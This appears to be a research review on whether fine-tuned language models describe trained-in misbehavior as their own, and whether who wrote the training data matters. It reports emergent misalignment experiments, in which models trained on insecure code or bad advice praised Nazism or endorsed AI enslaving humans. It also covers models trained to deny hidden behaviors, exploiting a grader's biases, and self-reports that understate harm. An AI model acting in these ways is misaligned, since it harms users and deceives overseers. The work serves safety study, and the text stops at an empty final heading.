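# Whether fine-tuned models attribute trained-in misbehavior to themselves depending on its source

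## What it means for a model to attribute a trained behavior to itself

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, then draws one according to those probabilities. Developers first train the model on a large collection of documents and then, in a stage called post-training, on conversations in which an AI assistant answers a user. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and a few thousand can be enough to teach the model a new behavior. In its most common form, each example pairs a request with a response, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the response more probable after the request.

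A model fine-tuned on examples of a habit can often describe that habit, even though none of the examples mentioned it. It is an open question whether the description depends on who wrote the examples: the model itself, another model, or people. The answer affects how far we can trust a model's account of its own faults. Researchers mostly study faults they trained in using text the model didn't write, but a fault that develops during ordinary training may come from the model's own text.

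Researchers call a model with a deliberately installed behavior a model organism, after the laboratory animals used in biology. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) write that such models are usually used to test whether a method for inspecting models can recover the known behavior. They also found that the training can damage other abilities. One published organism, which had learned to answer a car-buying question with only yes or no, gave no explanation when asked for its reasons. A model in that state cannot say much about itself either, so its silence about a habit is weak evidence that it does not attribute the habit to itself.

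Some trained habits spread well beyond the training task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning malicious or deceptive ones, about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and the rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1. This spread from a narrow set of harmful examples to broad misbehavior is called emergent misalignment. Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of training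 text also produce it.

Behavioral self-awareness is a model's ability to describe a behavior it learned in fine-tuning, without examples of that behavior in the prompt. The term implies nothing about experience. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trace behavioral self-awareness to an earlier experiment by Betley and others, in which fine-tuned models could describe habits they had been trained to follow but not to describe. In one setup, a model learns to choose a gamble over a smaller guaranteed sum and then rates its own appetite for risk from 0 to 100.

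### Self-generated and foreign data

Self-generated data are training examples sampled from the same model that then trains on them. Foreign data come from a different model or from people. Researchers also call these "on-policy" and "off-policy" data, a model's policy being its way of turning requests into responses. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens a model's successful attempts, usually runs on self-generated data. The standard demonstrations of emergent misalignment use foreign data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) classes the insecure-code examples as off-policy for the models that learn from them.

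Self-generated misbehavior is hard to obtain. A well-behaved model seldom gives bad advice unasked, and training it on unedited samples of its ordinary output would teach it almost nothing, because it already assigns them about the right probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues therefore instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then discarded every response containing a word that began with "a", solely so that the training set would differ from what the model would have produced anyway. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned", sampled number sequences full of sinister entries like 666 and 911, and left the instruction out of the training examples. A model trained on text it produced under such an instruction did write that text, but it would have been unlikely to do so unprompted.

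The forum post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning on example responses) draws a finer distinction between off-policy text, which a model wrote under some other instruction, and "off-model" text, which a different model wrote. In its experiments, models wrote in pirate speak on request and were then each trained on their own pirate text without the request. Performance barely suffered, except on an instruction-following test that penalizes the style itself. Training on another model's ordinary chat responses often did much more harm, especially to long mathematical reasoning.

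The difference between a model's own text and foreign text is thus a measurable matter of degree. Dubiński and colleagues had five models write wrong answers to 5,062 trivia questions. They scored each answer by its surprise, meaning how improbable it was under the model about to be trained, and sorted the answers into five training sets by score. The least surprising set consisted mostly of answers from the model itself and similar models, while the most surprising set came mostly from smaller or more distant models. At least one side effect of the training grew along this scale, in a pattern they describe as "graded rather than binary". A claim about "the model's own data" should therefore specify how the text was produced and how improbable it is under the model.

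### Three senses of self-attribution

A model that has learned to give bad advice might attribute that behavior to itself in three ways. It might describe itself as giving bad advice, recognize a particular piece of bad advice as something it wrote, or treat giving bad advice as typical of the kind of system it is. A language model may do one of these without the others, and researchers test them with different questions. People usually treat them as the same thing, with some reason, since a person who admits to lying will normally also recognize the lies.

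Self-description is what a model says about its own dispositions. Bozoukov and colleagues test it with direct questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) use four formats to ask a model whether it is aligned or misaligned: a choice between two labels, a number, a graded rating scale, and an unrelated question that the model answers in one of two languages, each standing for one of the labels. They average the results into a score between 0 and 1. A high score after harmful training does not by itself show that the model's answers are based on information specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' reports about themselves agree from one model to the next and predict other models' behavior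 nearly as well as the reporting model's own. The reports also understate harmful behavior compared with answers to the same question about a generic agent.

An authorship claim is about a particular text. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which a model reads a news article and two summaries of it, one written by the model and one by Anthropic's Claude, and picks its own. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. To do better, the model needs some sensitivity to how it writes, but it doesn't need to know whether its advice is any good.

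A model identifies with a behavior when it treats that behavior as characteristic of itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) show a model descriptions of two AI systems and ask which one it resembles more closely in its "values, tendencies, and typical behaviour". For example, one description might be of a cautious assistant that challenges stereotypes and the other of an assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary. The model compares 150 such pairs ten times each, with the order balanced so that a preference for the first option cannot decide the result. The authors acknowledge that a model might be reacting to surface features of the descriptions, but note that the results agree with those of another test they ran.

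The results of that other test reflect identification more than any ability of the model to tell its own prose from another's. The model sees an answer it gave next to an alternative and says which it would be more likely to produce. One of the two is always harmful and the other harmless, so a model that always chose the harmful option would appear to recognize all of its harmful answers and none of its harmless ones.

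Self-attribution also depends on what "itself" refers to. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. All the questions above go to the Assistant, because the answer appears in the assistant's turn of a conversation. If fine-tuning has made that character malicious, "I am misaligned" may just be what a malicious character would say. Weckauff and colleagues note of their own results that a model can give a consistent self-report without access to its internal states. Such a report can still be true, and so useful, but this is a reason to keep the three tests apart and to read each as a measurement of behavior.

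### A model that gives bad medical advice

The three can diverge widely, as they do in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on bad medical advice, another on risky financial advice, and a third on dangerous advice about extreme sports. On the identification test, these copies chose the description of the misaligned system in 96 to 100% of runs. The medical model also identified 88% of its harmful answers as the sort of thing it would produce, but it did no better than chance, or somewhat worse, on the harmless answers it had written.

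When the model had to choose which of two described systems it resembled, it almost always picked the bad one. But when asked directly where it stood between aligned and misaligned, it reported less misalignment than the financial model did, even though the two gave harmful answers at similarly high rates.

The evidence on authorship comes from Tagade and colleagues, who also trained Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on bad medical advice. Their model's ability to pick out its own news summaries fell to about chance. The two groups trained separate copies, so no single model took every test, and news summaries are very different from medical advice. Together, the results show near-complete identification with the misbehavior, a weak description of it, and no measurable ability to recognize its own writing, a combination that would be odd in a person. If a study used only one of these tests, its conclusion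 about whether the model "attributes the behavior to itself" would depend on which test it used.

### Why the author of the examples could matter

It is not obvious that the source of the examples should matter. In the supervised recipes that Wang and colleagues describe, the training objective counts only the tokens of the response, which don't include an author's name. The format also obscures the source, because every response appears in the assistant's turn regardless of who wrote it. Apart from randomness in training, two copies of a model trained on the same tokens in the same order would come out the same, even if the tokens had different authors.

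Source can therefore matter only through something that tends to go along with it, such as the text. Two authors who follow the same instruction write different things. When asked to lie about when the Korean War began, GPT-4.1 answered 1776 in one example that Dubiński and colleagues print, while Qwen3-32B answered 1953, the year the fighting stopped. The first answer is absurd, but the second could pass for an honest mistake, so a model might learn different lessons from them. The differences can also be invisible to a reader. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences from a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even after the experimenters remove every sequence that contains a number with negative associations, such as 666.

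The other is how well the model already predicts the text. This depends on both the text and the model, so the same response can be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another. Models register this familiarity without any label. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that post-trained models continue their own text with much more confidence than they continue text by other models.

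Three predictions about self-attribution seem reasonable. Published work gives grounds for each, but apparently nobody has compared them for this case.

A model might more readily attribute misbehavior to itself if it generated the training examples. Those examples use the phrasing it already uses as the Assistant, so there is less to suggest that another character is talking. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the model's confidence in the next token was highest when the text came from its default Assistant character and it was also reading as that character. This fits the idea, but next-token confidence is very different from a statement about oneself.

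The opposite is about as plausible. If the model already assigns high probability to its own text, training on that text changes the model less, and its self-description might not change. The pirate experiment is some evidence for this, at least for mathematical and reasoning ability. Examples from other sources would then change the self-description more because they change everything more. Both predictions could be true, the first for a given amount of learned misbehavior and this one for a given number of examples.

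Alternatively, only the content of the training examples may matter. Marks and colleagues hold that training on a response y to a request x moves the Assistant toward the sort of character that would say y in response to x. On this view, authorship matters only if it changes what the response reveals about the character. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that the same insecure code produced no comparable misalignment when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching purposes, and suggested that the assistant's perceived intent drives the effect. If this explanation is complete, self-generated and foreign examples that imply the same intent should leave a model with the same view of itself. The number-sequence results are hard to reconcile with this prediction, because the sequences were innocuous in any ordinary sense and their source still made a difference.

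No published study appears to have trained matched copies of a model on self-generated and foreign misbehavior and then compared what they say about themselves. *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on* (Chaurasia, Tan and Li, 2026) comes closest. It trained GPT-4.1 to admit to wrong answers and varied only whether the answers were its own mistakes or ones it never makes. But the study trained the admission rather than the mistakes, and it measured how honest the model was afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the model regarded the mistakes as characteristic of itself.

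## How a trained behavior enters a model's self-description

Most studies of how fine-tuning changes a model's self-description used training examples that the model did not write. They still show how far self-description shifts with such data, and they give some idea of what has to change inside a model to cause the shift.

The founding experiment on behavioral self-awareness (Betley et al., 2025) had two settings besides the gambles. In one, models learned to write insecure code. In the other, they learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model steers a person into saying a chosen word (such as "ring") without using the word or revealing its aim. Bozoukov and colleagues later reused all three settings.

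The questions that test for self-awareness give the model a lot of help. One states that the model was fine-tuned to choose between two lotteries in a particular way, and asks which way. Another lists ten words and asks which of them the model wants the user to say. A model can do well by favoring the right option from a short list, which is much easier than bringing up a habit that nobody has mentioned. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the founding result as evidence that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe their habits, but calls the ability unreliable.

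### One adapter and one direction

Bozoukov and colleagues wanted to know how small a change to the model is enough. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. Suppose a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA learns a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A, and the layer's output becomes

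h = (W + (α/r)BA)x,

where α is a fixed number that sets the strength of the correction. The rank, r, is far smaller than d or k, so training adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk.

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the correction to the output is α(a·x)b. The input x determines the size and sign of the correction, which always lies along the direction b. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

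One such adapter, on one matrix in one layer, produced self-aware answers nearly as often as rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Bozoukov and colleagues counted 100% of answers as self-aware in the gambling setting, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two target words in Make Me Say. The rank-32 adapters gave 100%, 82%, 72% and 68%. The single-layer figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best in each setting.

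A steering vector, which is simpler still, is a fixed list of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) at one layer, regardless of the input. The team first extracted a vector by comparing a layer's output with and without the adapter and taking the main direction of the difference. Adding that vector to the original model gave 76% for insecure code and 100% for gambling. The team also trained a vector from scratch to make the responses in the training examples more probable, which gave 87% for insecure code and 100% for gambling.

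The vector trained from scratch is the more informative of the two. Its training rewarded only the habit, such as writing insecure code, but adding this one vector to the model's activations also changed what the model said about its own code. The model therefore seems to acquire the habit and the self-description together, without separately learning a fact about itself.

However, that push may have nothing to do with the self. If the direction represents something like "insecure code", adding it might make the model more likely to answer "insecure" to many questions, including questions about a stranger's code. Asking the steered model about someone else's code would help distinguish these possibilities, but the questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list for this setting are all about the model's own code.

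They checked whether the direction was a general one for self-description. They trained separate copies of one Qwen model on gambling and on insecure code, then compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The values were mostly near zero and ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Removing the part of each gambling vector that lay along a code vector left self-aware answers about gambling at 92 to 100%. Applying a gambling vector to the code questions yielded only about 20% self-aware answers, and applying a code vector to the gambling questions yielded about 10%.

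The representations are domain-specific in that each habit has its own direction, and a model learns to describe a habit as part of acquiring it. Fine-tuning apparently does not activate a general ability to report whatever habits the model has. A model's success in describing its taste for gambles is therefore weak evidence that it could describe a habit of giving bad medical advice.

It also suggests an easy test of whether source matters. One could train one copy of a model on its own examples of a habit and another copy on examples of the same habit from a different source, then compare the two resulting directions. If they matched in direction and strength, the source of the examples could have little effect on the self-description.

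### Self-ratings before and after realignment

In February 2026, Vaugrante and colleagues extended the question from single habits to emergent misalignment, and added a stage in which the model unlearns the bad behavior. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They trained one copy of each model on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. In the added stage, called realignment, they trained each copy on the same kind of questions or tasks, but with correct answers or secure code.

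At every stage, the models rated themselves as harmless or harmful in the four question formats described earlier. The table gives the average ratings, where 0 is harmless and 1 is harmful.

| Training data | Model | Before training | After misaligned examples | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
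| Wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

To measure behavior, the experimenters gave each model 320 provocative prompts, took ten answers to each, and kept the most harmful one. The original models' harmfulness scores, also on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.07. The average rose to 0.71 after training on wrong trivia and 0.39 after training on insecure code, and realignment lowered it to 0.43 and 0.24, respectively. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between self-rating and measured harmfulness was 0.79. When choosing between harmless and harmful options in hypothetical scenarios, the trivia models picked the harmful option 92% of the time and the code models 19%.

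The full-size GPT-4.1 fits the headline result well, but the smaller models fit it less well. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 mini gave the most harmful answers of the three code models, at 0.56, but rated itself the least harmful. Both smaller code models rated themselves slightly more harmful after realignment than before. The smaller trivia models erred in the opposite direction. After realignment, their self-ratings had dropped to 0.26 and 0.17, although their measured harmfulness still averaged roughly 0.55.

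The correlation across 15 models obscures most of this. Three are the original models, which score near zero on both measures, and three are misaligned trivia models, which score near the top on both, so even a crude relationship would produce a high correlation. Self-ratings can also be completely wrong. Weckauff and colleagues found models that misbehaved at high rates while calling themselves aligned.

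Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may involve no introspection, but note that the ratings follow independent measurements of behavior and reverse after realignment. The reversal is good evidence that the ratings depend on the model's current state, but weaker evidence of introspection, because retraining on correct answers would presumably also restore a character that calls itself harmless.

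The gap between trivia and code could be mistaken for an effect of who wrote the data. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that the trivia models rate themselves worse because they became more misaligned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They rewrote misaligned training examples from advice into code while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into the text that a function returns. Models trained on the code versions gave fewer misaligned answers, with an average drop of 52.5%.

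Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning affects some prompts much more than others, and that these differences are predictable from the original model's activations. The closer a prompt's activations are to those of the training examples, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tends to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A question like "are you harmless or harmful?" is ordinary conversation, and is probably closer to a trivia question than to a coding task. Training on code might therefore shift self-ratings less than training on trivia, regardless of who wrote the examples. This is an extrapolation, because Li and colleagues measured harmful answers to ordinary chatbot prompts, not self-ratings.

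Their results are also some evidence against the idea that misaligned training data turn the Assistant into a malicious character. An instruction to play an evil character produced no such relationship between distance and harm, so they rejected a complete switch of persona as the explanation. Their evidence seems stronger against a complete switch than against a partial one that appears more in some contexts than in others.

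### Who wrote the misaligned examples

Papers on emergent misalignment usually name a dataset by its subject, and finding out who wrote it can take some work. The trivia questions come from *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025). Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues had GPT-4o generate the examples, then checked each one by hand. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 share a developer, so the text may not have been very improbable under GPT-4.1, even though a different model wrote it.

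*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues made the insecure code by processing a dataset that Hubinger and others released in 2024. In an exception to the usual practice, GPT-4o wrote new insecure code for that paper, along with wrong advice in eight fields including health, law and personal finance, and was apparently then trained on the results.

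It is not established who or what wrote the advice in the six datasets that Weckauff and colleagues used on Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. There is an indirect argument that Qwen did not generate most of it. Researchers reuse these texts on models from different developers, and at most one of those models could have generated any given text.

| Misaligned examples | Who wrote the responses | Model trained on them | Foreign to that model? |
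|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, original set | Adapted from a 2024 dataset by Hubinger and others | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 32B | Yes, as Dubiński and colleagues classify it |
| Wrong trivia answers, deception study | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | No |
| Wrong trivia answers, deception study | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash | Yes |
| Wrong trivia answers, realignment study | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1, mini and nano | Yes, though from the same developer |
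| Bad medical and risky financial advice | Not established | Qwen 2.5 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | To at least one of them, probably both |
| Extreme sports advice | Not established | Qwen 2.5 32B | Probably |
| Legal and security advice | Not established | Qwen 2.5 32B | Probably |
| Insecure code and wrong advice from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Apparently not |

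The exceptions provide a little evidence about the effect of source, but none about self-description. The GPT-4o experiments found substantial misalignment in every field, so emergent misalignment apparently doesn't require training text from another author. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. In the deception study, models learned to mislead on one subject, such as geography, and stay accurate on others. GPT-4o, trained on its own text, misled on the target subject 65% of the time. Among the other models trained on GPT-4o's text, the rate ranged from 45% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 92% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's rate is in the middle of that range, and the models differ in so many other ways that the comparison provides very little evidence about the effect of authorship.

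In the realignment study, GPT-4.1 rated itself 0.64 on the harmful scale after training on answers that GPT-4o wrote, so the rating can't depend on anything like a memory of having written them. Training on such answers in the assistant's turn is enough for a model to describe itself as harmful, whoever wrote them.

The gambling experiments support the same conclusion. The trained response in them is a choice between two options, which leaves almost no room for an author's style, but every answer still counted as self-aware. The self-awareness must therefore come almost entirely from the content of the choice.

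Training only on examples written by others can't show whether a model's own examples would have a larger or smaller effect, and comparing existing datasets does not help much. The trivia answers had a larger effect than the insecure code and were probably closer to GPT-4.1's own writing, but the two datasets also differ in format, subject and size. Until an experiment varies only who wrote the examples, published self-ratings are best read as measuring how readily a model takes on behavior that another author demonstrated. They may overstate or understate the self-awareness of a model whose misbehavior developed through its own attempts in reinforcement learning.

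### Self-knowledge or a picture of AI assistants in general

A chatbot that predicts it will sometimes flatter users is probably right, but it could have learned this from articles about chatbots. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar set out to separate a model's self-knowledge from such general knowledge.

The study used nine evaluations, covering demographic bias, general knowledge, giving in to pushback, gaming a task's scoring, misuse of tools and lying under pressure, among other things. Each evaluation is divided into conditions. In the pushback evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when a user disagrees. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model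 therefore scores well if it predicts higher rates for the conditions where it misbehaves more. The study covered nine models from six developers and tested three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were nearly useless, with an average correlation of 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. A control kept those questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, and the correlation was 0.28. The difference was within the margin of error, so the predictions were not measurably worse when the models weren't asked about themselves.

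Blandfort and Pawar also used other models' answers about themselves to predict a target model's behavior. The average of those answers correlated with the target's behavior at 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the target's own answers. Part of this advantage may come from averaging, which cancels out noise in individual answers. A fairer comparison uses a single model's answers, which correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior.

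The models predicted their own behavior poorly even on evaluations of agents that have to follow a company's policies, where up to 97% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. The general-knowledge test is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because only about 4% of the reliable variation there was specific to a model, which left little individual behavior to know. The study did not detect better self-prediction in larger models.

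The one consistent effect of first-person wording was to make models' predictions more favorable to themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Seeing the exact test questions reduced the gap to 9 points. On the general-knowledge test, where a high score is good, naming the model raised the prediction. This analysis was added after the test results were seen, so it carries less weight than the comparisons specified in advance.

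How much of this counts against the realignment study is debatable. Blandfort and Pawar asked about fine distinctions, such as the subjects in which a model gives in most often, and a model could fail at these and still know whether it is broadly harmful. Their main tests also used ordinary released models, which a general picture of AI assistants describes fairly well. That picture would be badly wrong for a GPT-4.1 that has learned to give wrong answers and then endorses violence. A model relying on it would have called itself harmless, and the flattering effect would have lowered its harmfulness rating further, so something in the fine-tuning evidently changed the answer.

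The fine-tuning could have changed the model's self-rating by changing its picture of AI assistants in general. One control is to ask the misaligned GPT-4.1 whether a typical AI assistant is harmless or harmful. If it also rated other assistants at 0.64, its self-rating would be weak evidence that it attributes the misbehavior to itself. In their self-assessment questions, Vaugrante and colleagues asked each model only about itself. This control seems to be the most important one missing from the evidence that fine-tuning shifts self-description, and any comparison of self-generated with foreign data would need it too.

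Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models about themselves directly. Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the rate they had measured in that same model. For question categories held out of the training, the correlation between DeepSeek-V4-Flash's predictions and its own yes-saying tendency rose from −0.17 to above 0.7, and the three other models in the experiment also improved.

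First, the training changed the behavior the model was learning to predict, so the tuned model partly described its earlier behavior. This drift was about five times as large in Llama 3.3 70B as in Gemma 4 31B. Second, the gains were limited to material similar to what the training covered. In a related experiment, models practiced predicting properties of their next answer to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on held-out prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but its ability to predict its behavior across situations barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Training on data from a model's own behavior can evidently teach it facts about itself, but it did not produce general self-knowledge in these experiments.

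### Training models to report what they learned

Introspection adapters partly counter this pessimism. Shenoy and colleagues started from one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and made several hundred fine-tuned copies, each with a known behavior such as downplaying fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in every context. They trained a single LoRA adapter across these copies so that any copy with the adapter attached would describe its own behavior in the first person. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

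The adapter also worked on models quite unlike those it was trained with. AuditBench is a collection of 56 models with hidden bad behaviors, all trained to deny them when asked. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. In another test, a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader reported 2 of its 52 implanted behaviors without the adapter and 16 with it.

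With the same adapter and the same questions, different models gave different and often correct answers, so the answers could not have come just from a general idea of what AI assistants are like. Information about a model's particular training must be present in its activations, and very little seems necessary for the model to report it. On Qwen3 14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer reached 69% of the full adapter's performance, which fits well with the single directions that Bozoukov and colleagues found.

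It is less clear that the model itself does the attributing. The adapter works somewhat like a diagnostic instrument whose readings are worded in the first person. It also gives many false alarms, because it tends to report the behaviors it was trained on even when a model lacks them. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that it produces introspection in a strict sense.

One test suggests that the adapter's answers partly reflect how a model differs from the ones the adapter was trained on. Researchers trained an adapter on copies of a model that already had a hidden behavior, so the behavior was present throughout. The adapter revealed it in 8 to 10% of answers. When the same behaviors entered a model only after the adapter's training, the figures were 22 and 26%. This matters for faults that develop gradually, since there may be no clean earlier model for comparison.

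The adapter study is also unusual because the base model wrote the training examples for most of the behaviors itself. It wrote them while instructed to behave in the desired way, and the fine-tuned copy learned from them without the instruction. For the other behaviors, Qwen 14B wrote the examples of rarely shown quirks, and GPT-4o mini wrote examples of following a crude rule of thumb, which Claude Sonnet 4 then edited. So there is already a large collection of models trained mainly on self-generated text.

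Without an adapter, such models described the implanted behavior in fewer than 10% of answers in Shenoy and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 models of three sizes. The gap between this figure and the 85% that Bozoukov and colleagues report for insecure code does not show that self-generated data weaken self-description, because the questions differed. Shenoy and colleagues mostly asked open questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, while the insecure-code questions nearly name the habit. Grouping the answers by who wrote each model's training examples, with the type of behavior held fixed, would be more informative.

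All of these experiments concern behaviors implanted on purpose. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied side effects instead. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B from a public repository, most of them made for unrelated purposes. They gave each version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and compared its compliance with the original model's. They then asked the models whether they had become safer, riskier, or neither in a given category.

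When asked directly, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 13 to 32% of the time, depending on the model family and test set. Random guessing would have scored 33%. The below-chance scores probably reflect a fixed habit of answering, since always giving the most common correct answer would have scored 44 to 65%.

Introspection adapters helped considerably. The best design, which receives the effect of fine-tuning on the activations as a separate input, was right 52 to 73% of the time. In the hardest test, with new models and new categories of harm, it scored 56% for Qwen and 52% for Gemma, only modestly better than always giving the most common answer (48% and 51%). Yoshida and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the model's activations instead of asking the model. It was competitive with the adapters throughout and beat them on average when the models were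 familiar and the categories were new. The activations therefore contain information about unintended changes, but these models did not use it well when asked directly.

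## How a model tells its own text from another author's

The author of a training example can directly affect whether a model treats the behavior as its own only if the model processes its own text differently from other text. Current chat models do, and the difference is easy to measure, but they are much worse at answering correctly when asked who wrote a text. As with the side effects of fine-tuning that Yoshida and colleagues studied, a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect.

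### Entropy on a model's own text

Entropy measures how undecided a model is about the next token. If the model gives each token v in its vocabulary the probability p_v, the entropy is

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v.

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability and 0.69 nats when it splits the probability evenly between two tokens. Surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. Dubiński and colleagues sorted their training answers by this measure. Entropy is the average surprise if the next token is drawn from the model's own probabilities. When the model gives nearly all the probability to one token and a different one comes next, entropy is low and surprise is high.

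Asvin G. and Lindsey compared five chat models with 27 to 72 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families. Each model answered the same 20 prompts, then read all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Not all five models had low entropy on Llama's answers, so predictable prose alone doesn't explain Llama's low entropy on them. The base version of Llama, which has no post-training, showed no such gap on the same texts.

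The median entropy of Llama 3.1 70B on its own chat output was 0.02 nats, roughly the entropy of putting 99.7% of the probability on one token and the rest on another. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74 nats, the same as an even choice among nearly six tokens. This comparison overstates the effect of authorship, because the format and subject matter differ too. The entropy gap between a model's own answers and other models' answers to the same prompts was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of about 70 billion weights and close to zero for models of about 2 billion. An experiment on authorship could therefore find no effect just because the model was too small.

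The effect also depends on training. OLMo 3 32B is an open model whose developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of post-training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table compares each checkpoint's entropy on its own text with its entropy on text by the five models above.

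| Checkpoint | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a gap that widened even more |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both used off-policy data here, so a model does not have to train on its own text to respond differently to it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found this surprising and do not have a full explanation. They raise one possibility, a feedback loop in which training on the assistant's turns makes the model more confident there, so it writes text with fewer surprising tokens, and reading that text makes it more confident still.

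Each checkpoint read its own output, so the text changed along with the model from stage to stage. Some of the widening gap may come from the text becoming more predictable. Even so, the gap complicates any comparison of self-generated with foreign misbehavior, because two copies of a model, one trained on each, might both end up with low entropy on whatever they now write, and a test after training might not distinguish them.

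To find out what lowers the entropy, the same researchers held a context fixed, added a single token, and measured the entropy at the next position. If H is the entropy before the added token, S is that token's surprise and H′ is the entropy afterwards, their results roughly follow a line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β.

The slope a was similar in every condition, so a more surprising token raised the entropy in both chat and web text. The constant β was near zero for the base model and for the chat model on web text, but strongly negative in chat format, so in a chat the entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as the model should have expected. Pushing the model's activations along directions that track surprise also changed the entropy, so the model's internal measure of surprise seems to be part of the cause.

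One can describe all of this without mentioning a self. A model becomes more confident when text matches its predictions, and its own text usually matches them best. Equally predictable text by another author would presumably have the same effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey call the phenomenon recognition, but the entropy results alone seem to show familiarity, most commonly because the model wrote the text.

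### Asking a model what it wrote

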